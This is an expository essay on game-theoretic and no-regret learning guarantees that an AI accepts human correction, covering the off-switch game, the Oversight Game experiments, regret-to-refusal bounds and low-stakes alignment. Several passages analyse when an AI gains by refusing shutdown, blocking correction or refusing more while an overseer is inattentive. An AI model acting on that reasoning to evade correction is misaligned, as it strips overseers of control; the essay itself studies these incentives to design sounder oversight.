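# No-regret guarantees for AI deference to human correction

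## Equilibrium claims about oversight and the regret alternative

The people who run an AI system usually want to keep the power to correct it or shut it down, but an AI may be able to block a correction if it can edit its own permissions, copy itself elsewhere or talk its operators out of a decision. Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to try, since it will not reach the goal once it is switched off. AI safety researchers call the willingness to accept correction *corrigibility*. Much of the formal work on it uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do.

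Game-theoretic work on AI oversight often ends in an equilibrium claim: the AI accepts correction when every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Online learning theory, which studies repeated decisions made with feedback, instead makes claims about a *learning rule*, the procedure by which a player changes its behaviour in response to past rounds. These claims limit the learner's *regret*, the amount it loses over many rounds compared with the best alternative behaviour. A no-regret guarantee for deference is an attempt to derive from such a limit that an AI will accept correction.

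One small repeated game can illustrate both kinds of claim. In each round, the AI either defers, letting the overseer's correction or shutdown take effect, or refuses, by blocking, bypassing or ignoring it. The overseer, the human or institution that can correct the AI, either monitors the round or trusts the AI. Both choose at the same time, and each then receives a payoff. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the AI's listed first in each cell.

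| | Overseer monitors | Overseer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| AI defers | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| AI refuses | 0, −1 | 1, −4 |

An AI that defers while the overseer is monitoring earns approval worth 1, and one that refuses earns nothing. When the overseer is not monitoring, an AI that defers abandons its task and gets no credit, while one that refuses finishes the task. Monitoring lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, and an unmonitored refusal lowers it by 4.

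A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. With the payoffs above, no pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium. If the overseer trusts, the AI does better to refuse; if the AI refuses, the overseer does better to monitor; if the overseer monitors, the AI does better to defer; and if the AI defers, the overseer does better to trust, since monitoring would waste money. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random. The overseer monitors half the time, which leaves the AI indifferent between deferring and refusing, and the AI refuses in a quarter of the rounds, which leaves the overseer indifferent between monitoring and trusting.

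Now suppose that a log exposes every refusal afterwards, so that the AI's payoff is 1 if it defers and 0 if it refuses, whatever the overseer does. Deferring is then always the AI's best response, the overseer's best response is to trust it, and this pair of actions is the only equilibrium. An equilibrium argument for deference therefore depends mostly on showing why the AI would get a higher payoff by deferring.

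### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an influential answer. A robot is considering one action, whose value to a human, *U*, may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's objective is the human's utility, but only the human knows *U*.

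Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance to *U* = +10 and a 40% chance to *U* = −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth 6, because the human lets the good action through and stops the bad one. In general, waiting for such a human is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as much as the robot would get by acting at once or switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it gains if it thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Waiting helps because a shutdown order carries information about what the human wants. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no such reason to wait.

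The result needs both an uncertain robot and a fairly rational human, and the surer the robot is, the more rational the human must be. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting in the example is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot still prefers to wait as long as the human errs less than 40% of the time. If the robot instead sees a 95% chance of +10 and a 5% chance of −10, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it stops deferring once the human errs more than 5% of the time. In the limit, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences has reason to defer only if the human is perfectly rational. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about its task and the toddler has poor judgement, so nobody would want the car to let the child switch it off.

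They also work out a case in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. Uncertainty pulls toward deference, and a confident estimate pulls against it. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model error as the chance *e* does above. They treat an erring human as a rational player who sometimes holds exactly the opposite preferences, and in those cases a cooperative game turns into a contest.

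Garber, Subramani and colleagues point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that feedback must also be free. For the more confident robot above, asking even a flawless human adds only half a point over acting at once. If using the human's time subtracts more than that from the payoff, the robot does better not to ask.

The number of rounds also matters. The original game has only one, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left sequential play to later work. If the game has many rounds and the robot can propose several actions, a shutdown order shows that the current proposal is bad, but obeying also gives up all later rounds, in which another proposal might turn out well. A robot that maximises total value may then do better to ignore the order, sit idle for a round and propose another action. Giving the human a third answer, "not that, but stay on", removes this particular conflict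 if the human uses it rationally.

Garber and colleagues add a case in which nobody errs, feedback is free and there is only one round. An AI writes code to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. If the AI always waits for approval, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, the average is 7/4, the best the pair can do. So an AI that shares a rational human's interests still acts without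 waiting for approval half the time, because each has information that the other lacks.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025) models a series of decisions rather than one, and deference that the AI learns rather than uncertainty that a designer builds in. It leaves a trained system unaltered and adds a thin layer of control around it. At each step the underlying system proposes an action, and the AI chooses either to *play*, which carries the action out, or to *ask*, which submits it to the human. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. The human can substitute another action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees; otherwise the proposed action goes ahead. Asking corresponds to deferring, and playing corresponds roughly to refusing. Overman and Bayati give the human no way to override an AI that plays,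 in order to isolate the AI's incentives. The off-switch game is a special case with a single decision and a human who always oversees and chooses between approval and shutdown.

Their central condition is that the interaction forms a *Markov potential game*. In a Markov game the players move between states, a policy is a player's rule for choosing in each state, and the value *V* of a pair of policies is a player's expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. The game has a potential if a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives. Whenever player *i* switches from policy π to π′ while the other player's policy stays fixed,

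$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

Each player then raises the same function when it improves its own reward. The players can improve their policies independently in small steps, and the pair will converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy alone. The easiest way to meet the condition is to give both players the same reward.

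The first theorem concerns autonomy. If the AI benefits from switching from asking to playing in some state, the switch cannot harm the human. This also requires the *ask-burden* assumption, that the part of the human's value outside the potential does not fall when the AI makes such a switch. The result follows because the AI's gain equals the rise in Φ, and the human's value changes by that rise plus a term that the assumption keeps nonnegative. With identical rewards the theorem is nearly empty, since whatever raises the AI's value raises the human's by definition. Overman and Bayati also prove an approximate version for rewards that consist of a shared part and private parts of size at most κ. The human can then lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 this is 400κ, so small private differences allow a fairly large loss.

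In the second theorem, both players receive a reward that is reduced for each unsafe action, each time the AI asks and each time the human oversees. If any pair of policies avoids unsafe actions, at least one such pair uses the least oversight, and neither player can increase the reward by switching to another policy that keeps the pair safe. Overman and Bayati call this an equilibrium within the safe set. Switching to an unsafe policy might still increase the reward. To rule this out for the best pair overall, they must assume that the penalty for unsafe actions is large enough and that every unsafe pair causes a violation with at least some minimum probability.

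Even if a safe equilibrium exists, learning may not converge to it. Suppose the AI never asks and the human never oversees. If the AI alone starts to ask, it lowers its own payoff and changes nothing else, because the human still trusts. The same is true if the human alone starts to oversee, because the AI still plays. So never asking and never overseeing is also a Nash equilibrium, however large the penalty. Depending on where it starts, learning may converge to this equilibrium instead of the safe one.

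In Overman and Bayati's experiments, the AI and the human avoided the bad equilibrium. In the first experiment, an agent was trained to reach a goal along dirt corridors on a 10 × 12 grid, and lava was then placed at three points on its route. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, while the rates of asking and overseeing settled at 28.2%, down from about half. The bad equilibrium was easy to avoid because the penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 for asking, so asking in front of lava was worthwhile if the human oversaw there more than about one time in 500. In a variant where the human's penalty for overseeing was ten times the AI's penalty for asking, the AI asked at about 40% of steps, the human oversaw at about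 32%, and violations again fell to zero.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark of tasks in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email or a smart lock. In one, the user asks the assistant to let everyone from an invitation email into the house from 8 p.m., without saying when access should end. Overman and Bayati fine-tuned two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the AI and one as the human, on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Over ten runs, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky decision points and the simulated human oversaw at 99.8%. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

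These results are good, but they are weak evidence about human overseers because a language model played the overseer. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work. The prompts also told both models to be careful with risky or ambiguous actions, and both already intervened at about 85% of the risky points at the start of training, so the pair began far from the equilibrium without oversight.

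### Play that goes in circles

The payoffs in the first table do not form a potential game. If an AI that refuses and an overseer who trusts take turns switching to their best responses, the overseer starts to monitor, the AI starts to defer, the overseer goes back to trusting, and the AI goes back to refusing. Each move raises the payoff of the player who makes it, so a potential function would have to increase at every step. This is impossible because the four moves return the players to where they started.

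Hartline (2026), *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review of the field for economists, describes a longer loop in a version of rock-paper-scissors where ties are very costly to both players. The row player starts with rock and the column player with scissors. The column player switches to paper, which beats rock, and the row player answers with scissors. The column player then switches to rock, the row player to paper, the column player to scissors, and the row player to rock. These six steps restore the opening position, and the cycle repeats forever.

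In the game's only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses among the three actions independently and with equal probability, which would produce a tie in a third of the rounds. The cycling players never tie. Their actions never settle, but over time the share of rounds taken up by each of the six pairs without a tie approaches one sixth.

Hartline gives a more general reason for doubt. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time, so simple learning rules cannot be expected to reach one quickly either. An argument that the AI defers at equilibrium gives an overseer little assurance if the two are still cycling, with an unseen refusal in each cycle.

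### External regret and the Hedge algorithm

Regret bounds do without an equilibrium. Let *T* be the horizon, the number of rounds that a guarantee covers; let *a*ₜ be the learner's action in round *t*; and let *u*ₜ(*a*) be what action *a* would have paid in that round. The learner's *external regret* is

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t),$$

the total payoff of the best single fixed action in hindsight, minus the payoff that the learner obtained. (Hartline divides this by the number of rounds.) A learning rule is *no-regret* if *R*_T/*T* goes to zero as the horizon grows. Total regret may keep growing, provided that it grows more slowly than *T*.

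Over the four-step loop, the AI collects 1, 0, 1 and 0, for a total of 2. It would also have collected 2 against the same overseer moves by always deferring or by always refusing. Its regret is therefore zero, even though it refused in half of the rounds.

A no-regret learner has to randomise. Suppose an overseer can predict the AI perfectly, and monitors whenever it is about to refuse and trusts whenever it is about to defer. With the payoffs in the first table, the AI gets a payoff of zero in every round, while one of the two fixed actions would have given it a positive payoff in at least half of them. Hartline proves that every deterministic learning rule can be exploited in this way.

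The standard remedy is the algorithm *Hedge*, also called exponential weights. It gives every action a starting weight of 1. In each round the learner picks an action with probability proportional to its weight, then learns the payoff every action would have had. It multiplies each action's weight by (1 + ε)^*u*, where *u* is that action's payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the learning rate. With ε = 1 and payoffs of 0 or 1, an action's weight doubles in each round where its payoff would have been 1. The table shows Hedge applied to an AI whose overseer monitors for two rounds and then trusts for two, with the same payoffs as before. The probabilities match those of a four-round example in Hartline's review.

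| Round | Overseer | Weights (defer, refuse) | Probability of deferring | Action that pays 1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | monitors | 1, 1 | 1/2 | defer | 1/2 |
| 2 | monitors | 2, 1 | 2/3 | defer | 2/3 |
| 3 | trusts | 4, 1 | 4/5 | refuse | 1/5 |
| 4 | trusts | 4, 2 | 2/3 | refuse | 1/3 |

The expected total is 1.7. Either fixed action would have earned 2, so the expected regret is 0.3, or 0.075 per round. The learner does badly in round 3, when the overseer's behaviour changes, and then begins to shift toward the other action. After round 4 the weights are 4 and 4, so it is again equally likely to choose either action. Over longer horizons the learner should use a smaller ε, which makes it slower to adapt but harder to mislead. With the right choice of ε, the regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever the overseer does.

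Hedge requires the payoffs of both actions, including the one not taken. An AI that defers may be unable to learn what the payoff from refusing would have been. Some learning rules work without this information. Hartline describes one that runs Hedge on estimated payoffs, but it must occasionally try each action at random, so the AI would sometimes refuse just to estimate that payoff.

### What each kind of claim covers

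| | Equilibrium claim | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the other player | The overseer plays the equilibrium strategy | None: the overseer may be erratic or hostile |
| Assumption about the AI | It plays a best response to the overseer | It follows a no-regret learning rule |
| Conclusion | Neither player gains by changing alone | The AI's total payoff falls little short of the best fixed action's |
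| Period | Every round at equilibrium, and none before it | The whole horizon, early rounds included, but only in total |

The main advantage of a regret bound over an equilibrium claim is that it assumes less about the overseer. Real overseers get tired, change their policies and make mistakes, and an equilibrium claim needs separate support once they depart from the strategy it assumes. However, a regret bound covers only a total across rounds, so it doesn't show what the AI will do in any particular round. Neither kind of claim implies deference unless deferring benefits the AI. In the first table, the AI refuses a quarter of the time at equilibrium and half the time in a loop where it has zero regret.

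## How a regret bound becomes a limit on refusals

A regret bound limits how much payoff an AI loses, but an overseer wants to know how often the AI will refuse. The *payoff gap* connects the two. It is the smallest amount by which the AI's payoff from deferring exceeds its payoff from refusing in any round. If every refusal loses the AI at least that much, an AI that has lost little can't have refused often.

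### The conversion

Suppose that the payoff gap is *D* > 0, so that *u*ₜ(defer) − *u*ₜ(refuse) is at least *D* in every round, and let *N* be the number of refusals in *T* rounds. Compare the AI with one that always defers. Whenever the AI defers, the two earn the same. Whenever it refuses, the always-deferring AI earns at least *D* more. Adding up the rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\text{defer}) - u_t(a_t)\big] \;\ge\; D\,N.$$

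External regret measures the AI against the best fixed action in hindsight, so it is at least as large as the left-hand side. Therefore *D* × *N* ≤ *R*_T, and averaging over the AI's random choices gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{D}.$$

Hartline bounds the total expected regret of an AI that runs Hedge, the algorithm that shifts probability toward actions with higher past payoffs. Over *T* rounds, the bound is 2*h*√(*T* ln *k*), where *k* is the number of actions, *h* is the size of the payoff range, and the learning rate ε is √(ln *k*/*T*). If the AI can either defer or refuse, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and deferring has a payoff 0.2 higher than refusing, then regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 166.5. Dividing by 0.2 gives at most 833 expected refusals, or 8.3% of rounds. Over a million rounds, a hundred times as many, the limit rises only tenfold to 8,326 expected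 refusals, so the permitted rate falls to 0.83%.

Extra actions make little difference to the bound. With one way to defer and nine ways to refuse, where every refusal has a reward at least 0.2 lower than deferring, the limit is about 1,517 refusals over 10,000 rounds.

### How often Hedge refuses

The bound covers the worst sequence of payoffs that satisfies the gap, but Hedge's behaviour can be calculated directly if the payoff from deferring is exactly 0.2 higher in every round. Both actions start with equal weight, so the AI refuses with probability one half in round 1. With a horizon of 10,000, the learning rate is about 0.0083, and the weight of refusing relative to deferring falls by less than 0.2% per round. The probability of refusing is still 16% in round 1,000, but it falls to about 1 in 4,000 by round 5,000. The expected total is about 418 refusals, three quarters of them in the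 first 1,000 rounds.

That is half of what the bound allows, partly because the bound is loose. A sharper bound from earlier work, given in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018), allows about 470.

The number of refusals still grows with the horizon, even though the problem is equally easy at every length. The standard learning rate is smaller for longer horizons, so an AI set up for a million rounds starts out learning ten times more slowly than one set up for 10,000. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that this version of Hedge has regret of order √*T* even if one action always loses nothing and every other action always loses 1. Restarting the algorithm at intervals that double in length doesn't help.

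A learning rate that starts high and shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds played, keeps the same worst-case guarantee up to a constant factor. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that when there is a gap *D* between the best action and the rest, this rate also keeps regret below a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon. The learner needs roughly (ln *k*)/*D*² rounds to tell which action is better, and after that the weight on the worse actions shrinks fast enough that the total regret from later rounds is finite. The last column of the table uses their rate of 2√(ln *k*/*t*).

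| Horizon | Refusals allowed by Hartline's bound | Expected refusals, fixed rate | Expected refusals, decreasing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 263 (26%) | 133 | 15.5 |
| 10,000 | 833 (8.3%) | 418 | 15.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,326 (0.83%) | 4,165 | 15.5 |

The last two columns assume a constant gap of 0.2. Mourtada and Gaïffas found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and random losses: regret stayed small and flat with the decreasing rate, and was of order √*T* with the fixed one.

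If designers were sure of the gap, they could reduce refusals further with *follow the leader*, a rule that always picks the action with the highest total so far. Deferring would have the highest total after one round, so the AI would refuse at most once. But the rule is deterministic, so an overseer who can predict it can exploit it. Hedge protects against this, though it refuses a few more times when the gap does exist.

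### Where the gap comes from

The gap only has to hold on average, not for every realised payoff. It is enough that, in each round, the expected payoff given everything that has happened so far is at least *D* higher for deferring than for refusing, provided that the AI can't see the outcome of that round's chance events before it chooses.

An overseer can therefore create a gap by monitoring at random. In the first table of the previous section, the AI gets 1 for deferring while monitored or refusing while unmonitored, and 0 otherwise. If the overseer monitors with probability *p*, the AI averages *p* by deferring and 1 − *p* by refusing, so the gap is 2*p* − 1. Monitoring 60% of rounds gives a gap of 0.2 and the limit of 833 refusals given above. At 51%, the gap is only 0.02 and the limit rises to 8,326 refusals in 10,000 rounds. At 50%, the rate in the game's equilibrium, there is no gap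 and the conversion gives no limit.

Committing to monitor 60% of the time raises the overseer's average payoff per round from −1 in equilibrium to no worse than about −0.73. Monitoring lowers the payoff by 0.6 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, 833 refusals, of which 40% go unmonitored at a loss of 4 each, lower it by about another 0.13 per round.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves a general version of this. It shows that a player facing any no-regret learner can secure nearly the *Stackelberg value* per round, which is the most the player can get by announcing a strategy first and letting the other respond. The result requires that no mixture of the learner's other actions always does at least as well as any one of its actions. The proof uses the same division. The first player adjusts the announced strategy slightly, so that every response except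 the intended one lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount. Since the learner's total regret grows more slowly than *T*, so does the number of rounds in which it gives another response.

In the off-switch game, the gap is how much more waiting is worth than acting at once. For the less confident robot in the earlier example, waiting was worth 6 and acting at once was worth 2. If it faced a new action of this kind in every round, the gap would be 4 on a payoff range of 20, which is again 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The more confident robot gained only half a point by waiting, so its rescaled gap is 0.025, and the limit is about 6,660 refusals in 10,000 rounds. The same learning rule therefore gives a much weaker guarantee for a confident AI.

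### When refusing pays, or sometimes pays

The gap is a difference in the AI's own payoff, however training or design has set it. The overseer's losses affect the gap only if they also reduce that payoff. Suppose refusing gives the AI a payoff 0.2 higher in every round, perhaps because it is rewarded for finishing tasks and corrections interrupt them. The same algebra now limits how often the AI defers, so better learning makes it refuse more reliably. Over 10,000 rounds, it defers at most 833 times on average and refuses at least 9,167 times.

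Between these cases lies an AI that usually does better to defer but sometimes does better to refuse, for instance when the overseer is distracted. Define the shortfall of a round as the amount by which *u*ₜ(defer) − *u*ₜ(refuse) falls below *D*, or zero if it doesn't, and let *C* be the sum of the shortfalls. Comparing the AI with one that always defers then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T] + C}{D}.$$

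Suppose the overseer is inattentive in 500 of 10,000 rounds, and refusing in those rounds yields 0.2 more than deferring. Each of them has a shortfall of 0.4, so *C* is 200 and the limit rises from 833 to 1,833.

An AI that can recognise inattention could come close to this limit. If it refuses only in the 500 rounds when the overseer is inattentive, it earns 100 more than it would by always deferring, so its regret against always deferring is −100. It could then refuse 500 more times while the overseer is attentive before its regret reached zero. If the overseer is inattentive in 5% of rounds indefinitely, the limit never falls below 10% of rounds, however long the AI learns.

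Inattention does less damage if it occurs only early on. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove a version of their result that requires the best action's total payoff to lead every other action's by at least *D* per round on average, but only from some round τ onward. The earlier rounds add a term of order √(τ ln *k*) to the regret bound, which does not grow with the horizon.

Limited feedback also causes refusals, because an AI that sees only the payoff of the action it took must sometimes refuse to learn the payoff of refusing. In the simple algorithm that Hartline builds from Hedge, random exploration alone makes the AI refuse in at least 2.6% of 10,000 rounds, or about 259 times. The best regret bound Hartline cites for this family of algorithms gives a limit of 1,548 refusals at a gap of 0.2, nearly twice the limit with full feedback.

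Better algorithms exist for this case as well. Zimmert and Seldin introduced one in *Tsallis-INF* (2018). Its regret is of order √*T* at worst but grows only logarithmically when a gap exists, even if an adversary corrupts the payoffs by a bounded total amount. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, sharpened the analysis. For two actions, and up to a constant factor, their bound on regret is

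$$\frac{1}{D}\log(TD^2) + \sqrt{\frac{C}{D}\log\frac{TD}{C}},$$

where *C* is the total corruption and each logarithm counts as at least 1. With no corruption and a gap of 0.2, the bound rises by about 77% between 10,000 rounds and a million, where a bound of order √*T* would rise tenfold. Corruption raises regret only in proportion to its square root, apart from the logarithm. However, this improves only the regret term of the conversion. The term *C*/*D* remains, because the algorithm can't make an AI treat a profitable refusal as a mistake.

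### The overseer's regret is a separate matter

The overseer can also follow a no-regret learning rule. The guarantee then limits how much more the overseer loses than it would have under the best fixed oversight policy, such as always monitoring, and does not directly affect what the AI does.

If the AI in the first table refuses in all 10,000 rounds, the overseer gets −1 per round by monitoring and −4 by trusting. The payoff range is 4 and monitoring yields 3 more than trusting, so an overseer who runs Hedge will trust in at most 222 rounds on average. The overseer learns to monitor almost all the time and gets close to the highest possible payoff against this AI, but the AI never defers.

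Low regret for the overseer can work against deference. If the AI always defers, an overseer who keeps monitoring 60% of rounds gets −0.6 per round, while one who always trusts gets 0. The monitoring that made the AI defer therefore leaves the overseer with regret of 0.6 per round. A no-regret overseer would remove this regret by starting to trust the AI. An overseer who wants to rely on the AI-side bound has to keep monitoring even after it seems unnecessary.

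### When both sides have low regret

If both players have no regret, their record of play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a joint distribution over pairs of actions. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair from it and tells each player its own part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action and ignoring the mediator. (Correlated equilibrium, a stricter notion, also lets a player reconsider after hearing the recommendation.)

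Hartline explains the link to regret. Suppose the mediator picks one of the past rounds at random and recommends the actions the players took in it. A player's average gain from switching to a fixed action then equals that player's regret per round against that action. So the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium if and only if neither player has positive regret.

For the first table, this settles how often the AI refuses. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of rounds in which the AI defers while the overseer monitors and trusts, and let *c* and *d* be the corresponding shares for refusals. The AI has no regret if *d* ≥ *c* and *a* ≥ *b*. The overseer has no regret if *b* ≥ 3*d* and 3*c* ≥ *a*. Together these give

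$$d \;\ge\; c \;\ge\; \tfrac{a}{3} \;\ge\; \tfrac{b}{3} \;\ge\; d,$$

so all the terms are equal, with *a* = *b* = 3/8 and *c* = *d* = 1/8. The AI refuses in a quarter of all rounds, as in the Nash equilibrium, and the share doesn't fall as learning continues. When both sides learn without regret in this game, the AI refuses more often in the long run than when it learns against an overseer who simply monitors 60% of the time.

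In the four-step loop of best responses, the AI refused half the time with zero regret, but the overseer's regret was half a point per round. A no-regret overseer would not stay in that loop, so the loop doesn't contradict the limit on refusals.

*On No-Regret Learning, Fictitious Play, and Nash Equilibrium* (Jafari, Greenwald and colleagues) reports that no-regret play converges to Nash equilibrium in games with two actions per player and in games solvable by repeatedly deleting dominated actions. An action is *strictly dominated* if another one gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The oversight game is of the second kind when a log exposes every refusal, because refusing is then dominated. But in a three-action game devised by the economist Lloyd Shapley, play cycles instead of converging, and each phase lasts longer than the one before.

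Even where the record converges, it describes only how often the AI refuses. Refusing in a quarter of rounds could mean refusing every fourth round, or deferring for long stretches and then refusing many times in a row. An overseer who knows the record exactly therefore still can't predict what the AI will do next.

### Dominated actions can survive

No-regret play does not necessarily rule out strictly dominated actions. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of such actions. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) adapts the example into a game with four actions, which is easy to restate in terms of oversight. The AI and the overseer communicate through one of two channels. The AI gets 1 if it uses the overseer's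 channel and 0 if it doesn't, and loses 1/3 if it refuses.

| AI's action | Overseer on channel 1 | Overseer on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defer on channel 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse on channel 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Defer on channel 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse on channel 2 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

On either channel, refusing gives the AI a payoff 1/3 lower than deferring. Suppose the overseer switches channel every round, and the AI always uses the right channel and always refuses. Its payoff is 2/3 per round. Always deferring on the same channel would have matched the overseer only half the time, for an average payoff of 1/2. The AI's regret is therefore −1/6 per round, even though refusing loses it 1/3 each time. In the original game, both players have four such actions, and both can have negative regret while playing only dominated ones. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that this remains possible for any penalty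 up to one half.

The conversion fails here because no single action beats every refusal. Deferring on channel 1 beats refusing on channel 1 in every round, but it does worse than refusing on channel 2 whenever the overseer is there. External regret compares the AI only with fixed actions, so what the AI gains by matching channels offsets what it loses by refusing. A valid bound on refusals needs one deferring action whose payoff is at least *D* higher than that of every refusing action in every round. With only two actions, a gap between them ensures this. An AI with many ways to defer or refuse may have a gap between each refusal and its nearest deferring counterpart without meeting this condition.

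Knowing which learning rule the AI follows can limit refusals even when the regret bound alone does not. Hedge compares the accumulated payoffs of the two actions on the same channel, and refusing falls further behind in every round regardless of what the overseer does. With the standard learning rate and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, Hedge refuses about 237 times in this game, although zero regret would be compatible with 10,000 refusals. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a broad class of no-regret rules abandons dominated actions in the long run, because these rules play only near-best responses to the other player's average past behaviour and a dominated action is never a best response. Their argument also covers exponential weights, the family that includes Hedge.

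Boone and Mertikopoulos go further and study what players do from round to round, for a class of learning rules that includes Hedge and several related rules. They consider sets of actions where any player who deviates alone does worse. They prove that these are exactly the sets that learning stays close to and converges to, with high probability, if it starts nearby. The smallest such sets contain no dominated actions.

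In the oversight game with a log, deferring and trusting form such a set by themselves, because either player would do strictly worse by changing alone. From a favourable start, Hedge with a fixed learning rate approaches this pair at a geometric rate, but its probability of refusing never reaches exactly zero. Rules based on Euclidean projection can reach the pair exactly in a finite number of rounds. In the game without a log, no single pair forms such a set, and the smallest one contains all four combinations of actions, including refusals.

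## When a bound on the average is enough, and when one refusal is too many

How useful a regret bound is depends on how much damage one decision can do. With a payoff gap of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard bound for Hedge allows up to 833 refusals in 10,000 rounds. An overseer could accept that if each refusal wastes an hour of work that someone can redo. But the bound offers no protection if a single refusal could let the AI copy itself out of the overseer's reach.

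### Low-stakes alignment

The strongest case for relying on averages comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who suggested in 2021 that researchers first solve alignment for *low-stakes* decisions. Stakes are low when no small number of decisions matters much, and people care only about the AI's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. If the AI's inputs change, it may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

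Let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected utility if the AI gives output *y* in round *t* and then behaves as an aligned model would in every later round. Let ρ be the largest difference that the choice of output can make to *U*ₜ in any round, and let *k* be the delay, in rounds, between a decision and the retraining that uses it. Christiano's target is a total utility within O(ρ*k*√*T*) of an aligned model's, where O(·) leaves out a constant factor.

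Suppose one decision can lose at most $100 and developers retrain the AI after every decision. If the constant factor is 1, the target permits a loss of $100,000 over a million decisions, or 10 cents per decision. If retraining lags by 1,000 decisions, the permitted loss is $100 million, the most the AI could lose over those million decisions. The target limits the loss only if the lag *k* is smaller than √*T*.

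Developers could reduce the harm from delay by running *k* copies of a learner in rotation, so that each copy has its feedback before its next turn. Each copy then plays *T*/*k* rounds with regret of order ρ√(*T*/*k*), so the total regret across all *k* copies is of order ρ√(*kT*). In the example with a lag of 1,000 decisions, that is about $3 of regret per decision instead of $100.

Christiano's argument for the target starts from the utility of making the aligned decision in every round, and replaces those decisions with the AI's actual ones, one round at a time. Suppose that three aligned decisions are worth 100. With the AI's own decision in round 1 and aligned ones afterwards, the total is 97. With its own decisions in rounds 1 and 2 it is 96, and with all three it is still 96. The losses of 3, 1 and 0 add up to the whole difference of 4. In general, if *y*ₜ is the AI's decision and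 *y*ₜ\* the aligned one,

$$\text{total loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big].$$

Since *U*ₜ includes everything that follows from a decision, lasting damage counts in full in the round that caused it. The algebra still holds if one decision could permanently disable the off switch, but ρ would then be so large that a bound proportional to it would be useless.

If developers could compute *U*ₜ, they could train the AI on it with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters in small steps to reduce a loss. This method has regret of order √*T* if the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate hollows where training could get stuck). Neural networks do not have convex losses, and Christiano concedes that he cannot prove the bound for them. He argues that when gradient descent misses the best parameters, it makes both aligned and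 unaligned models worse, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. This is a reason to expect something like the bound, and he thought the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it.

Developers can't compute *U*ₜ either, because the effects of some decisions take years to appear. Christiano would settle for a weaker target, in which the AI does as well in expectation as an aligned model, given what anyone can know at the time.

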